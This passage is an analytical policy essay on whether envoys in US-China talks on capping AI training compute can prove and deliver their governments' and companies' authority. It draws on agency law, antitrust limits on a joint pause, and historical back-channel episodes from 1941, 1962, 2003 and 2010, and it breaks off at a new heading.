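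The US government is still deciding how to approach proof of authority for AI agents. In February 2026 a NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asked how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In mid-November NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invited comments and described the project as a possibility. Booth and colleagues planned to begin with agents inside a single enterprise and to postpone work on outside agents from untrusted sources, which is the work two rival governments would need.

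Internet engineers have come a little closer to that problem. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends applying existing standards to AI agents instead of inventing new ones. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has adopted the draft. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) addresses agents that belong to different organisations, but it is an individual proposal with no formal standing.

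No negotiators are known to have used signed mandates, commitments or designated-verifier proofs in talks on AI limits. The work on AI agents concerns shopping and business software. Someone may have used digital proof in a secret channel, but would have had little reason to say so.

Even if a government adopted all of these methods, it would prove only that someone had used certain keys to sign a text. Even a mandate signed with the Chinese leader's own key would not be evidence that Beijing could make its laboratories comply, or that it would still want to later.

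## The sceptics' case that nobody in the room can deliver

Even if the researcher and the diplomat in Singapore both proved that their governments had authorised them to agree to a cap, a sceptic could still expect the cap to fail. No single agency in Washington or Beijing controls everything a cap would require, and the companies that train the models may not be legally free to promise each other a pause. Each side could mean to keep its word and then find that it couldn't, which Putnam called involuntary defection.

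### The expertise-authority gap

In both capitals, according to the Asia Society, the people who know most about testing advanced AI models often have little power to give orders, while those who have the power know too little about the models. It calls this the expertise-authority gap. It also divides the work of governing advanced AI into five functions and finds that no agency in either country combines them. The main bodies are roughly these:

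| Function | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); Energy Department, for nuclear risks | Research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| National-security review | National Security Agency and civilian cyber agencies | Ministries of State Security and Public Security; the military |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | National Development and Reform Commission; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
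| Diplomacy | State Department; Treasury | Foreign ministry; commerce ministry |
| Political approval | The president | Xi Jinping and the party leadership |

Some bodies belong in more than one row. China's Cyberspace Administration, for example, controls online content and data, and companies also need its clearance for generative AI services.

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, has more experience of testing advanced models than any other American agency. It cannot license a model or stop a release, and laboratories submit to its tests voluntarily. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job, and in June officials reportedly told the agency to pause publication of its test results. An executive order of 2 June set up a classified process for testing models' ability to carry out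 cyberattacks, with up to 30 days of access before release, but developers can decline to take part.

China's foreign ministry represents the country in international talks on AI, but the Asia Society says it lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the bodies that run AI policy at home. It cannot tell the National Development and Reform Commission which data centres to plan, or the Cyberspace Administration which models to clear. The commerce ministry, which handled the 2026 talks, has more leverage because it administers export controls, but higher-ranking bodies can intervene in sensitive cases.

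An agreed phrase in a foreign ministry statement would reveal little about whether Beijing could deliver a cap. The Asia Society's analysts would look instead for access to people who influence Xi, such as Cai Qi, his chief of staff, who sits on the party commission above the Cyberspace Administration. Some of the most important people on AI rarely meet foreign counterparts, so an envoy's claim to have their support would be hard to check.

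Dividing authority among many agencies can sharply reduce the chance that a government does what it agreed to. In an invented example, if a cap needed the cooperation of five agencies and each independently had a 90 percent chance of cooperating, all five would cooperate only 59 percent of the time. Assuming independence may be too pessimistic, because a direct order from Xi would affect all five at once. The government is less likely to carry out the cap if the leader approves it but leaves the details to the agencies.

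### Who went to Geneva

The Asia Society's main test case is the Geneva meeting of May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation. Neither government put its arms-control officials in charge.

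Accounts of the American team differ. The Asia Society says generalists from diplomacy and the National Security Council staffed the channel. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes a team of technical experts who met political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The disagreement is partly about what counts as technical. Chhabra and Center worked on technology policy, but neither of their posts involved testing models. The Commerce Department, which housed the government's testing institute, also sent people, so the delegation may have included some specialists. In both accounts, diplomats or political officials led the Chinese side. By the Asia Society's reasoning, the diplomats could not have directed China's AI regulators even if they had agreed to something.

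Neither the channel nor the State Department envoy's position survived the change of administration in January 2025. The Asia Society's main explanation is that no institution with technical capacity and authority over advanced models backed the talks. The survival of the testing institute, renamed CAISI, supports this explanation. If the institute had run the dialogue, some of the people and knowledge might have lasted too.

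But the incoming administration had shown little interest in the dialogue, by Sullivan's account. It could have told CAISI's staff not to go. Talks resumed after Mythos, although neither government had closed the gap between expertise and authority. Political interest therefore seems a better explanation than the gap for why the talks stopped and restarted. The gap may explain why the leaders' endorsements have led to so little beyond more talks.

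### Divided agencies and a new Congress

By November 2026 the divisions in Washington were public. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Bessent said he was frustrated with the Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, for being slow to restrict exports of certain Nvidia chips to China. Bessent was leading the AI dialogue, and he was in an open dispute with the department that includes CAISI, whose experts he would need. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that China could see the fight and that officials there "don't really know who they can talk to".

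Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and Guo thinks this has left Trump less room to deliver what he promises. She pointed out that a trade deal for each side to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods was still unfinished shortly before the Shenzhen summit. She asked how the governments could discuss anything broader if they could not deliver even that.

Her doubts about tariffs may not apply to AI limits. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* reports that Democrats in Congress have called for stronger protections against AI. The new Congress might therefore be more willing than the old one to pass a law that binds the laboratories. A treaty would need votes from both parties in any case. Congress could also upset a deal by passing a law on another subject. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that Beijing would probably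 treat a pending bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment as "a pretty big red line".

The US government has already shown that it can restrain an AI laboratory without a new law. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that on 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic an export-control order restricting foreign access to the company's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from all public use, and the government later lifted the controls on Fable. The episode is good evidence that an administration can quickly keep a finished model off the market, but much weaker evidence that it could stop a company for several years from training a larger one in the United States.

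### What a company's representative can promise

Suppose the Singapore group had also invited a vice-president of an American laboratory, who said the company would stop at 10^27 operations if its rivals did. Whether that promise would bind the company depends first on agency law, the rules on when one person's acts bind another person or an organisation.

The vice-president has actual authority if the company has told her that she may make such a promise, or she can reasonably infer this from her instructions and her job. She may also bind the company through apparent authority, which exists if the company's own words or conduct have led the other side to reasonably believe that she can commit it. A letter from the board introducing her as its negotiator could create apparent authority, but her own assurance that she speaks for the company could not. If she says her board would have to approve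 the deal, the others can hardly claim they thought she could bind the company alone.

A chief executive can usually commit a company to ordinary business, such as renting computing power or selling subscriptions, but not to anything unusual and far-reaching. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the board of directors manages the company or directs those who do. A promise to train no larger model for several years would probably need the board's approval, and an outsider who knew how companies work would have reason to ask for proof of it. The natural proof is a copy of the board's resolution certified by the company's secretary, the nearest corporate equivalent of full powers.

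The directors also have legal duties to the company and its shareholders, which they would have to consider before giving up a larger model. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists these fiduciary duties among the legal risks of any joint slowdown. How far a chief executive can commit the company also depends on their hold over the board. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and could replace reluctant directors. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days.

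The companies' leaders have already signed one joint text. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Trump signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026 with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. Trump called it "morally binding". It covers internal controls and outside audits but includes no pause or penalties.

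Under the accord, each company is to have an independent board committee that receives the auditors' reports, according to CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*. On 3 December the White House said the companies would aim to have these committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. That would be four months after the executives signed. A government relying on a company to observe a compute cap would want the board to decide before the executives sign.

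Executives can still deliver a lot inside their own companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, whether or not its rivals did the same. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reports that by late November he had confirmed that Anthropic had delayed initial training of its next model by six weeks. The legal difficulty begins when a company promises its rivals that it will slow down.

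### Antitrust limits on a pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which means weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But they treat some as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification, and these ordinarily include agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could look very much like such an agreement. The act also covers trade with foreign nations, so a pact between an American and a Chinese laboratory would not be safe merely because one is abroad.

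The risk depends on how the laboratories arrange the pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers stop work when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities. The table adds a rough judgement of how far a rival could rely on each version.

| Version | Antitrust risk | Could a rival rely on it? |
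|---|---|---|
| Each laboratory decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Hardly |
| Laboratories sign a contract to pause together | High | Yes, if it is lawful |
| Each signs with the same auditor and pauses when any laboratory's model fails | Intermediate | Largely, if it is lawful |
| A law requires the pause | None | Yes, if the government enforces it |

Clear triggers, inspections and penalties would give rivals good reason to trust a contract to pause, but they would also increase the legal danger by giving a court clear evidence of an agreement to limit output. If the pact was unlawful, it would be unenforceable even if every board had approved it unanimously.

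Safety may not be an accepted defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, treating it as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

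That litigation began on 18 September 2026, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their complaint treats Amodei's September essay as the offer and later statements by other executives as the acceptance. The plaintiffs cite no leaked documents or private meetings. These are only allegations, but executives now face the risk that a public statement too vague for a Chinese negotiator to rely on will still be definite enough to get their company sued.

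Amodei had written that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal opinion everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with rivals. He may well be right about discussion, since sharing information about a dangerous flaw is much easier to defend than agreeing on a release date. The question of a joint slowdown was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put it to a panel of contributors.

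The Singapore cap would largely avoid this problem if both governments imposed it by law, because a company that obeys a legal order is not conspiring with its rivals. The vice-president's offer to stop if others did would not have that protection. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree on a framework for pacing development, in a joint statement hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026). Their request would not protect the companies either, because it does not change federal antitrust law.

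### The July 2026 statement

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 workers at AI laboratories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down at that time. An American participant in Singapore would therefore misdescribe the statement by arguing that the laboratories would welcome a cap because these workers had already asked for a slowdown.

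Most signers of the employees' statement could not have committed their employers. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied the public list on the day of publication, when it had 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) gives a count from that evening, when the signers made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but an employee's signature is not a company decision, even when the employee is the chief executive.

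Two companies endorsed the statement in their own names. Anthropic said it supported the petition, and OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman also said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the text was not purely the workers' own. These endorsements are good evidence that both companies wanted the government to prepare for a slowdown, but neither included a promise to stop training at any threshold.

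Anthropic had come closer to a promise in June, when it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This was still a prediction about its own conduct, and it depended on companies it did not control. Its later commitment to outside evaluators was firmer because Anthropic could carry it out alone.

Remarks in private meetings are even weaker evidence, and few are well documented. Altman told reporters on the record that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI development. This shows that the subject came up, but not what OpenAI offered to do. At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in June, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition on AI standards, according to two unnamed people cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. An OpenAI briefing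 says that Altman proposed an international forum on testing. The lunch produced no binding commitments, and several accounts described it as a conversation rather than a negotiation.

### Smaller agreements and clearer authority

People who favour talks can accept much of this and ask for less. MacCarthy and Schonander want the US-China dialogue to be a regular exchange of technical methods, in which the two sides don't trade concessions. They point to the 2024 understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government already thought so, and the two sides had to negotiate only when and how to say it. Whether negotiators can deliver matters much less when each side promises only what it would do anyway.

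An agreement can also be small enough for one agency to carry out. If each agency has a 90 percent chance of cooperating, an agreement that needs one agency is much more likely to be carried out than an agreement that needs five. The US Energy Department, for example, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, and the Asia Society thinks that chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the most manageable early subject for technical exchange. But a modest exchange may still depend on someone higher up. CAISI could hardly promise to send a Chinese institute its test results every quarter if the White House could tell it to stop publishing them. Small agreements also leave out the cap, which would require a sacrifice that neither government has said it will make.

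Better-matched delegations might help with the details. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend sending senior officials with technical experts, so that those who understand a proposal and those who can approve it hear the same discussion. Finding a Chinese counterpart for CAISI is harder. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutes, some of which test models, but it has no regulatory power of its own. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make its participation awkward. The Asia Society still sees such experts as the most likely source of the working-level knowledge and trust that an official channel will need.

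One of several possible remedies for the antitrust problem is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a law on joint research, as Felstead suggests. Courts already judge the ventures the act covers by the rule of reason, and the partners can limit any damages to actual losses. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to add an exception for safety pauses. Felstead would limit the exception to pauses agreed through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

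A quicker route is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies how it would respond to a plan they have described. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, has said that any leading laboratory with a concern would get a meeting, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But the department's assurances would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. A law would be a far safer basis for a pause, and Amodei wrote in late November that only a legal mandate could ensure that every company complied. Congress had not passed such a law by early December.

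The most hopeful reply to the sceptics is that talks can create the authority that negotiators lack. A government that has to send a delegation must decide who leads it, who speaks about testing and who approves the instructions. The Asia Society hopes that the dialogue will push both governments to build the institutions they need, and thinks it could lead China to concentrate its testing in fewer and stronger bodies. There is little evidence of this so far. Washington's executive order on testing came less than three weeks after the May 2026 summit, but Mythos had already given Washington a strong reason to act. Both governments chose leaders for the talks, but the two they chose, Bessent and He Lifeng, were already running the trade negotiations.

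The Singapore group could apply the same idea on a small scale. Before arguing further about how high the cap should be, each team could write down which office would have to issue the order to the laboratories, under what law, and which other offices could block it. If the researcher named the Cyberspace Administration and the diplomat named the Commerce Department, the group would know whom to invite to its next meeting. If neither team could name an office, both governments would need to settle that at home before a mandate to agree to a cap meant much.

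## Where the views part, and what past misjudgements show

Suppose the researcher in Singapore names the Cyberspace Administration and adds that it has already approved the text. The retired general fears trusting a false claim and wants proof before the Americans say anything more. The diplomat fears that demanding proof would end the talks and lose a real offer. The history of diplomacy outside AI has examples of both mistakes.

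### The John Doe associates, 1941

In December 1940 two American Catholic missionaries, Bishop James Walsh and Father James Drought, began secret talks with two Japanese, Tadao Ikawa and a colonel from the Army Ministry, about repairing relations between their countries. Butow's book about the group, *The John Doe Associates* (1974), takes its title from the State Department's nickname for them.

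On 9 April 1941 the group gave the State Department a draft agreement. Japan would withdraw its troops from China, and the United States would recognise Manchukuo, the state Japan had set up in Manchuria. Washington would also stop helping China's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, if the Chinese refused to make peace. Hornbeck (1941) reports in *Memorandum by the Adviser on Political Relations (Hornbeck)* that the associates said the people who controlled Japanese policy were already committed to the plan in principle.

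Secretary of State Cordell Hull checked this claim with the Japanese ambassador, Admiral Kichisaburo Nomura. *The "Magic" Background of Pearl Harbor*, a history that draws on decoded Japanese cables, says that Nomura had helped to write the draft but had not yet shown it to his government. On 16 April Hull told him that they were not negotiating, because Tokyo had not authorised Nomura to do so. The draft did not bind the United States, and it could become a basis for negotiations only if Tokyo approved it and ordered Nomura to present it. Hull also worried that Japan's military leaders might ignore any points he accepted.

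Hull's caution did not reach Tokyo. Nomura reported that Hull favoured the proposal, and he cabled a Japanese text on 17 April but did not cable the English one until 30 April. In *Memoirs of Prince Konoye* (1946), an account he finished in March 1942, Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoye called the proposal "the American proposal". He had some reason to, since the Americans in the group had presented the first version. But the State Department, in its heading for the draft in *Record of conversations*, described it as coming through "private American and Japanese individuals".

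Japan's civilian and military leaders met on the evening of 18 April and favoured accepting the proposal with some conditions. Foreign Minister Yosuke Matsuoka, on his way home from Europe, thought it had come from his own conversation with the American ambassador in Moscow. Back in Tokyo, he judged it to be 70 percent ill will and asked for two weeks to think. Both he and the leaders who favoured the proposal thought it was an American offer.

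Tokyo spent more than three weeks revising the April text, and Nomura gave Hull a Japanese draft on 12 May. The United States presented its own draft on 31 May. Anyone in Tokyo who believed Washington had written the April text could easily have seen the American draft as a retreat. The confusion did not cause the war, though. Butow (1996), in *How Roosevelt Attacked Japan at Pearl Harbor*, attributes the war to decisions that Japan's leaders made themselves.

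Historians still disagree about how much backing the plan had in Japan. On 6 May Hornbeck noted that Nomura was having to "sell" it to his government, or at least to the foreign ministry, which suggested that the associates had exaggerated its support. *A bolt from the blue* publishes a document that shows contact between Nomura and the Japanese navy, and challenges the older view that he worked on the draft independently of Tokyo. *Documentary discovery* publishes the changes that Japan's armed services and foreign ministry wanted on 21 April. They wanted few, which suggests real support. The associates may have been roughly right about the army and navy, and wrong about Matsuoka.

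### A lunch in Washington, 1962

On 26 October 1962, when an American attack on Cuba seemed increasingly likely, the television reporter John Scali had lunch with Aleksandr Feklisov, the KGB's chief in Washington. Scali then told the State Department that Feklisov had suggested a way out of the crisis. The Soviet Union would dismantle its missile bases in Cuba under United Nations supervision, Fidel Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons, and the United States would promise not to invade. Fursenko and Naftali write in *Using KGB Documents* that Secretary of State Dean Rusk considered this the first concrete offer from the Soviet leadership.

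The Americans knew who Feklisov was because the FBI had told Scali. A private letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also seemed to confirm his authority. It arrived late that afternoon and proposed that Soviet ships would carry no more arms to Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The letter did not offer to remove the missiles already there, but President Kennedy's advisers thought Feklisov's terms elaborated on it.

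The resemblance was weak evidence. The UN secretary-general, U Thant, had been suggesting a similar formula since 24 October, so Scali and Feklisov could have arrived at it without instructions. Asking the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, would have been a better check. By Feklisov's account, he was still telling Dobrynin about the lunch when Scali asked to meet again that evening.

Three decades later, scholars learned from KGB files that Moscow had not initiated the proposal. Feklisov reported in his cable home that Scali had suggested the deal. Fursenko and Naftali could not establish which man's account was right. The cable reached Moscow on the afternoon of 27 October, and the KGB chairman's office held it for four hours. By the time the foreign ministry received a copy, Khrushchev had sent a second letter, demanding that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey.

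The White House saw this as a change of terms and sent Scali to complain to Feklisov. But Khrushchev had never made the offer he seemed to be withdrawing. Another president might have decided that Khrushchev could not keep his word for a day and given up on diplomacy. Kennedy instead sent his brother Robert to Dobrynin with a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove the missiles from Turkey. The mistake about Feklisov did little damage, mainly because Kennedy settled the crisis through Dobrynin, who could reach Khrushchev.

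### The Swiss fax, 2003

On 4 May 2003, soon after the United States invaded Iraq, the Swiss ambassador in Tehran, Tim Guldimann, faxed the State Department a one-page "Roadmap" for talks. Guldimann carried messages between the American and Iranian governments. Under the Roadmap, Iran would discuss its weapons programmes, its support for militant groups and Israel's right to exist, and it wanted security guarantees and an end to sanctions.

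*2003 Memo Says Iranian Leaders Backed Talks* (Kessler, 2007) quotes at length from Guldimann's covering letter, which set out the claim of authority. Sadegh Kharrazi, Iran's ambassador to France, had told Guldimann that he had gone through every word of the text with the president, the foreign minister and Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and that Khamenei accepted 85 to 90 percent of it. Kharrazi was the foreign minister's nephew and a brother-in-law of Khamenei's son, so he could plausibly have had such a conversation, but Guldimann had only his word for it.

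In Frontline's *The "Grand Bargain" Fax*, Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, says he and his colleagues wondered which parts of the message were Iranian and which were Swiss. When they compared the fax with what Iranian intelligence officials were saying face to face, the two did not match. Frontline's *Richard Armitage* adds that he also doubted the fax because those officials were refusing to cooperate on terrorism and would not hand over suspects.

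This comparison was less informative than it looked. Kharrazi had said the matter was so secret that only the three leaders knew of it. If that was true, intelligence officers would have kept following their old instructions, as they did. The mismatch would have been strong evidence against the offer only if Khamenei would have told those officers about it.

The United States had a better way to check whether Iran's government stood behind the roadmap. Its diplomats were meeting Javad Zarif, Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, at about that time and could have asked him. In the correspondence printed with Middle East Forum's *The Guldimann Memorandum*, the journalist Barbara Slavin says that Zarif had edited the roadmap. Washington never answered the fax, and an official later said that it had rebuked the Swiss for exceeding their diplomatic mandate (Arms Control Wonk, 2006).

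People who were close to the events still disagree about who approved the offer. Gary Sick, who had advised two presidents on Iran, told Frontline that he had talked to the people who drafted it and that all of Iran's key leaders received it for approval. Hossein Shariatmadari, the editor of the Iranian newspaper Kayhan, was certain that Khamenei had nothing to do with it. Mohammad Ali Abtahi, an Iranian vice-president at the time, said only that it was unclear whether all levels of the leadership had agreed. He may have said this because only some leaders had approved the offer, or because it had become dangerous to defend.

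Michael Rubin, a former Pentagon official, argues in the Middle East Forum article that Guldimann was the real author. He points out that the document had no signature or letterhead, but a deniable offer would probably have lacked both too. His better argument is that Iran already had more direct channels, so it is unclear why Khamenei would have chosen this one.

The consequences of ignoring the fax are just as uncertain. Flynt Leverett, who was responsible for the Middle East on the National Security Council until 2003, thought the proposal extraordinary and noted that Iran was not yet enriching uranium. If Khamenei had approved it, the United States may have missed a chance to limit Iran's nuclear programme early. But John Bolton, a senior State Department official at the time, opposed the idea regardless of who had sent it, and Leverett blames opposition from the vice-president and the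 defence secretary. Proof of authority might therefore not have changed the American response.

### A shopkeeper from Quetta, 2010

In 2010 NATO and Afghan officials met three times with a man who said he was Mullah Akhtar Muhammad Mansour, a senior member of the Taliban's ruling council and a former aviation minister. NATO flew him from Pakistan to Kabul, where he went to the presidential palace. President Hamid Karzai denied a New York Times report that the two had met, according to Reuters' *Karzai denies having met "fake" Taliban leader* (2010). "We gave him a lot of money," a Western diplomat said in a report carried by Dawn.

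Doubts arose at the third meeting. According to Time, Afghan officials then showed photographs of the man to people who knew the real Mansour and learned that he was someone else. MPR News' *Taliban representative involved in Afghan talks said to be impostor* (2010) questions why this took so long, since several former Taliban sat in the Afghan parliament and on the peace council Karzai had set up. Officials could have shown them a photograph before the first flight.

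The man was probably a shopkeeper from the Pakistani city of Quetta, but The Independent's *Nato 'duped by impostor who posed as Taliban negotiator'* also considered whether the Taliban or Pakistani intelligence had sent him. The deception later made it easier for the Taliban to disown Tayyab Agha, another envoy, who may really have represented them. The Express Tribune's *Reconciliation talks* reported that when American officials disclosed their meetings with Agha, a Taliban spokesman cited the shopkeeper and suggested that somebody might have impersonated Agha too.

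### Which mistake costs more?

In these cases, trusting the wrong person did limited harm because nobody had yet given up much. The shopkeeper took money and wasted some months. In 1941 and 1962 the harm came later, when the government stated its real position and seemed to be going back on an offer it had never made. This could easily happen over a cap on training compute. If American officials believed that China had offered a cap of 10^27 operations and Chinese officials then proposed 3 × 10^27, the Americans might accuse them of bad faith.

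Dismissing the Iranian offer may have done far more harm than any of this, but only if Khamenei had approved it and Washington would otherwise have pursued it. The four cases support the diplomat in Singapore, who wants to keep talking, slightly more than the general, but they don't support acting on an envoy's word alone.

Famous cases are a biased sample, however. Journalists write about impostors because impostors embarrass somebody, while a genuine envoy whom a government ignored may go home and never mention it. Suppose governments had wrongly trusted 50 people and wrongly dismissed another 50. If half of the false envoys and a tenth of the genuine ones became known, historians would find 25 cases of misplaced trust and only 5 of misplaced doubt, and would conclude that misplaced trust was five times as common. Successful back channels also become famous, which makes unofficial envoys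 look more reliable than they are.

Less famous contacts show how often an approach leads nowhere. In 1945 Japanese diplomats and officers in several European cities sent peace feelers. According to the CIA's *Memoranda President Japanese Feelers*, these were mostly local initiatives with at most tacit approval from Tokyo, and they did not lead to the messages through which Japan surrendered. American leaders were right not to rely on them, because they were reading Japan's coded cables and knew that none of these envoys had real backing, as the National WWII Museum's *Pretty Little Phrases* explains. Few participants in informal talks on AI will have comparable evidence.

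The disagreement about how much harm each kind of misjudgement does also matters less when a check is easy to carry out. In the earlier example of 1,000 envoys, believing everyone would lose 2,500 in total, dismissing everyone would gain nothing, and believing only those who passed two independent tests would gain 215.

If a genuine offer were worth 20 instead of 1, as it might be when war is close, believing everyone would gain 3,200. Testing would still do better, gaining 4,832, if there were time for it. A historian could learn more about the real balance by tracing what became of every unofficial approach recorded in one government's archive over a decade, including the dull ones.

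### Does asking for proof end deniability?

People disagree on this question in the 2003 case too. Vali Nasr, who has written about Shia politics, told Frontline that whoever sent the roadmap was taking a huge risk and wanted some assurance of a response before going further. He assumed the senders hoped Washington would test the offer by replying, and that Iran might then have produced something more concrete. If he is right, a government that insists on proof before showing any interest will drive away the envoys it most wants to meet.

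Patrick Clawson, of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, thought that an offer could be both secret and credible. He noted that intelligence services had handled the breakthroughs between Israel and its neighbours, using discreet people whom their leaders listened to. A spoken message from the intelligence chief of Iran's Revolutionary Guards would have impressed him more than a fax. Kharrazi, by contrast, had lost his post as deputy foreign minister over unauthorised contacts with Americans. Clawson conceded that Iran had probably authorised those contacts, and it later gave Kharrazi another high post. A government that wants deniability may have to treat a loyal envoy as a rogue, so an envoy's past disgrace is hard to interpret.

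Hull's demand for approval in 1941 spread the secret. Nomura's cable seeking that approval went to a meeting of about ten ministers, officers and officials, who worried about leaks and argued over whether to tell Japan's ally Germany. On 4 May Matsuoka gave orders to inform the German and Italian ambassadors. Japan's military attaché in Berlin soon sent word that he opposed the negotiations and that his whole office might resign.

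But Hull wanted the Japanese government to approve a text as a basis for negotiations, and many people had to take part in that decision. If Hull had asked only whether the prime minister knew of the private talks and wanted them to continue, Konoye could have answered alone.

Asking for reassurance need not end a conversation either. At their second meeting in 1962, Feklisov repeatedly asked Scali whether he spoke for the White House. Scali replied that he had authorisation from the highest level, and they went on talking. The Northern Ireland and Oslo talks also continued after the checks made during them. Exposure can be more damaging, since the American talks with Tayyab Agha broke down after his identity became public.

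A request for proof is therefore safest when one or two people can answer it and the answer leaves nothing to publish. A private word from the principal to a guarantor meets both conditions, and a designated-verifier proof (which convinces only its recipient) could too. Asking for a cabinet decision or a signed letter is riskier because it involves more people and leaves a record that could be published. In Singapore, the general could ask the researcher to name one official the Chinese ambassador could phone, instead of asking for the ministry's approval of the text.

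It would help to know how often a request for proof of authority has ended a channel that would otherwise have survived. Researchers could compare channels in which someone asked for proof with similar ones in which nobody did, and count how many of each leaked or broke down within six months. Negotiators probably ask for proof more often when they are already suspicious, so the comparison would have to allow for that.

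### Does a mandate last long enough to be worth checking?

Some experienced negotiators would say that the general's question is out of date by the time anyone answers it. Khrushchev demanded more on 27 October 1962 than he had on 26 October. If the White House had asked Feklisov to confirm his proposal by cabling Moscow, the answer would have come back after the new demand. In 1941 most of Japan's leaders favoured the draft on 18 April, but by 3 May they had approved Matsuoka's revision, which removed Japan's promise not to advance southward by force. The Konoye cabinet fell that October.

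AI policy can change abruptly too, as the end of the Geneva channel showed. A mandate that an American envoy holds in December 2026 will soon have to survive a new Congress, and any cap that takes more than about two years to negotiate will need the next president's support.

The answer depends on how long the next step takes. If mandates have a 5 percent chance of lapsing in any month, about 86 percent would still be in force after three months, but only 29 percent after two years. A check made in Singapore would therefore be a good guide to whether Beijing would support a second meeting in the spring, but not to whether it would still want a cap in 2028. The Americans should make their most demanding check shortly before they give something up, and repeat it if the signing is delayed by some months.

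A mandate also needs to last only until the negotiator has done something that binds later governments. Norway's oral promise about Greenland, for example, still bound the country fourteen years later. A treaty on AI would also bind later governments, but a political commitment would not.

Confirming authority can still be useful when the mandate is likely to lapse. If the Americans know that Beijing authorised an offer in December and withdrew it in March, they can ask what changed. They can learn nothing from the withdrawal if they never knew whether the offer was real. Historians could gather better evidence on how long mandates last from channels whose files are now open, by recording when each envoy was instructed and when the principal changed or abandoned those instructions. Even fifty such intervals would give negotiators a more reliable figure than the invented 5 percent.

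### If inspectors could see a breach

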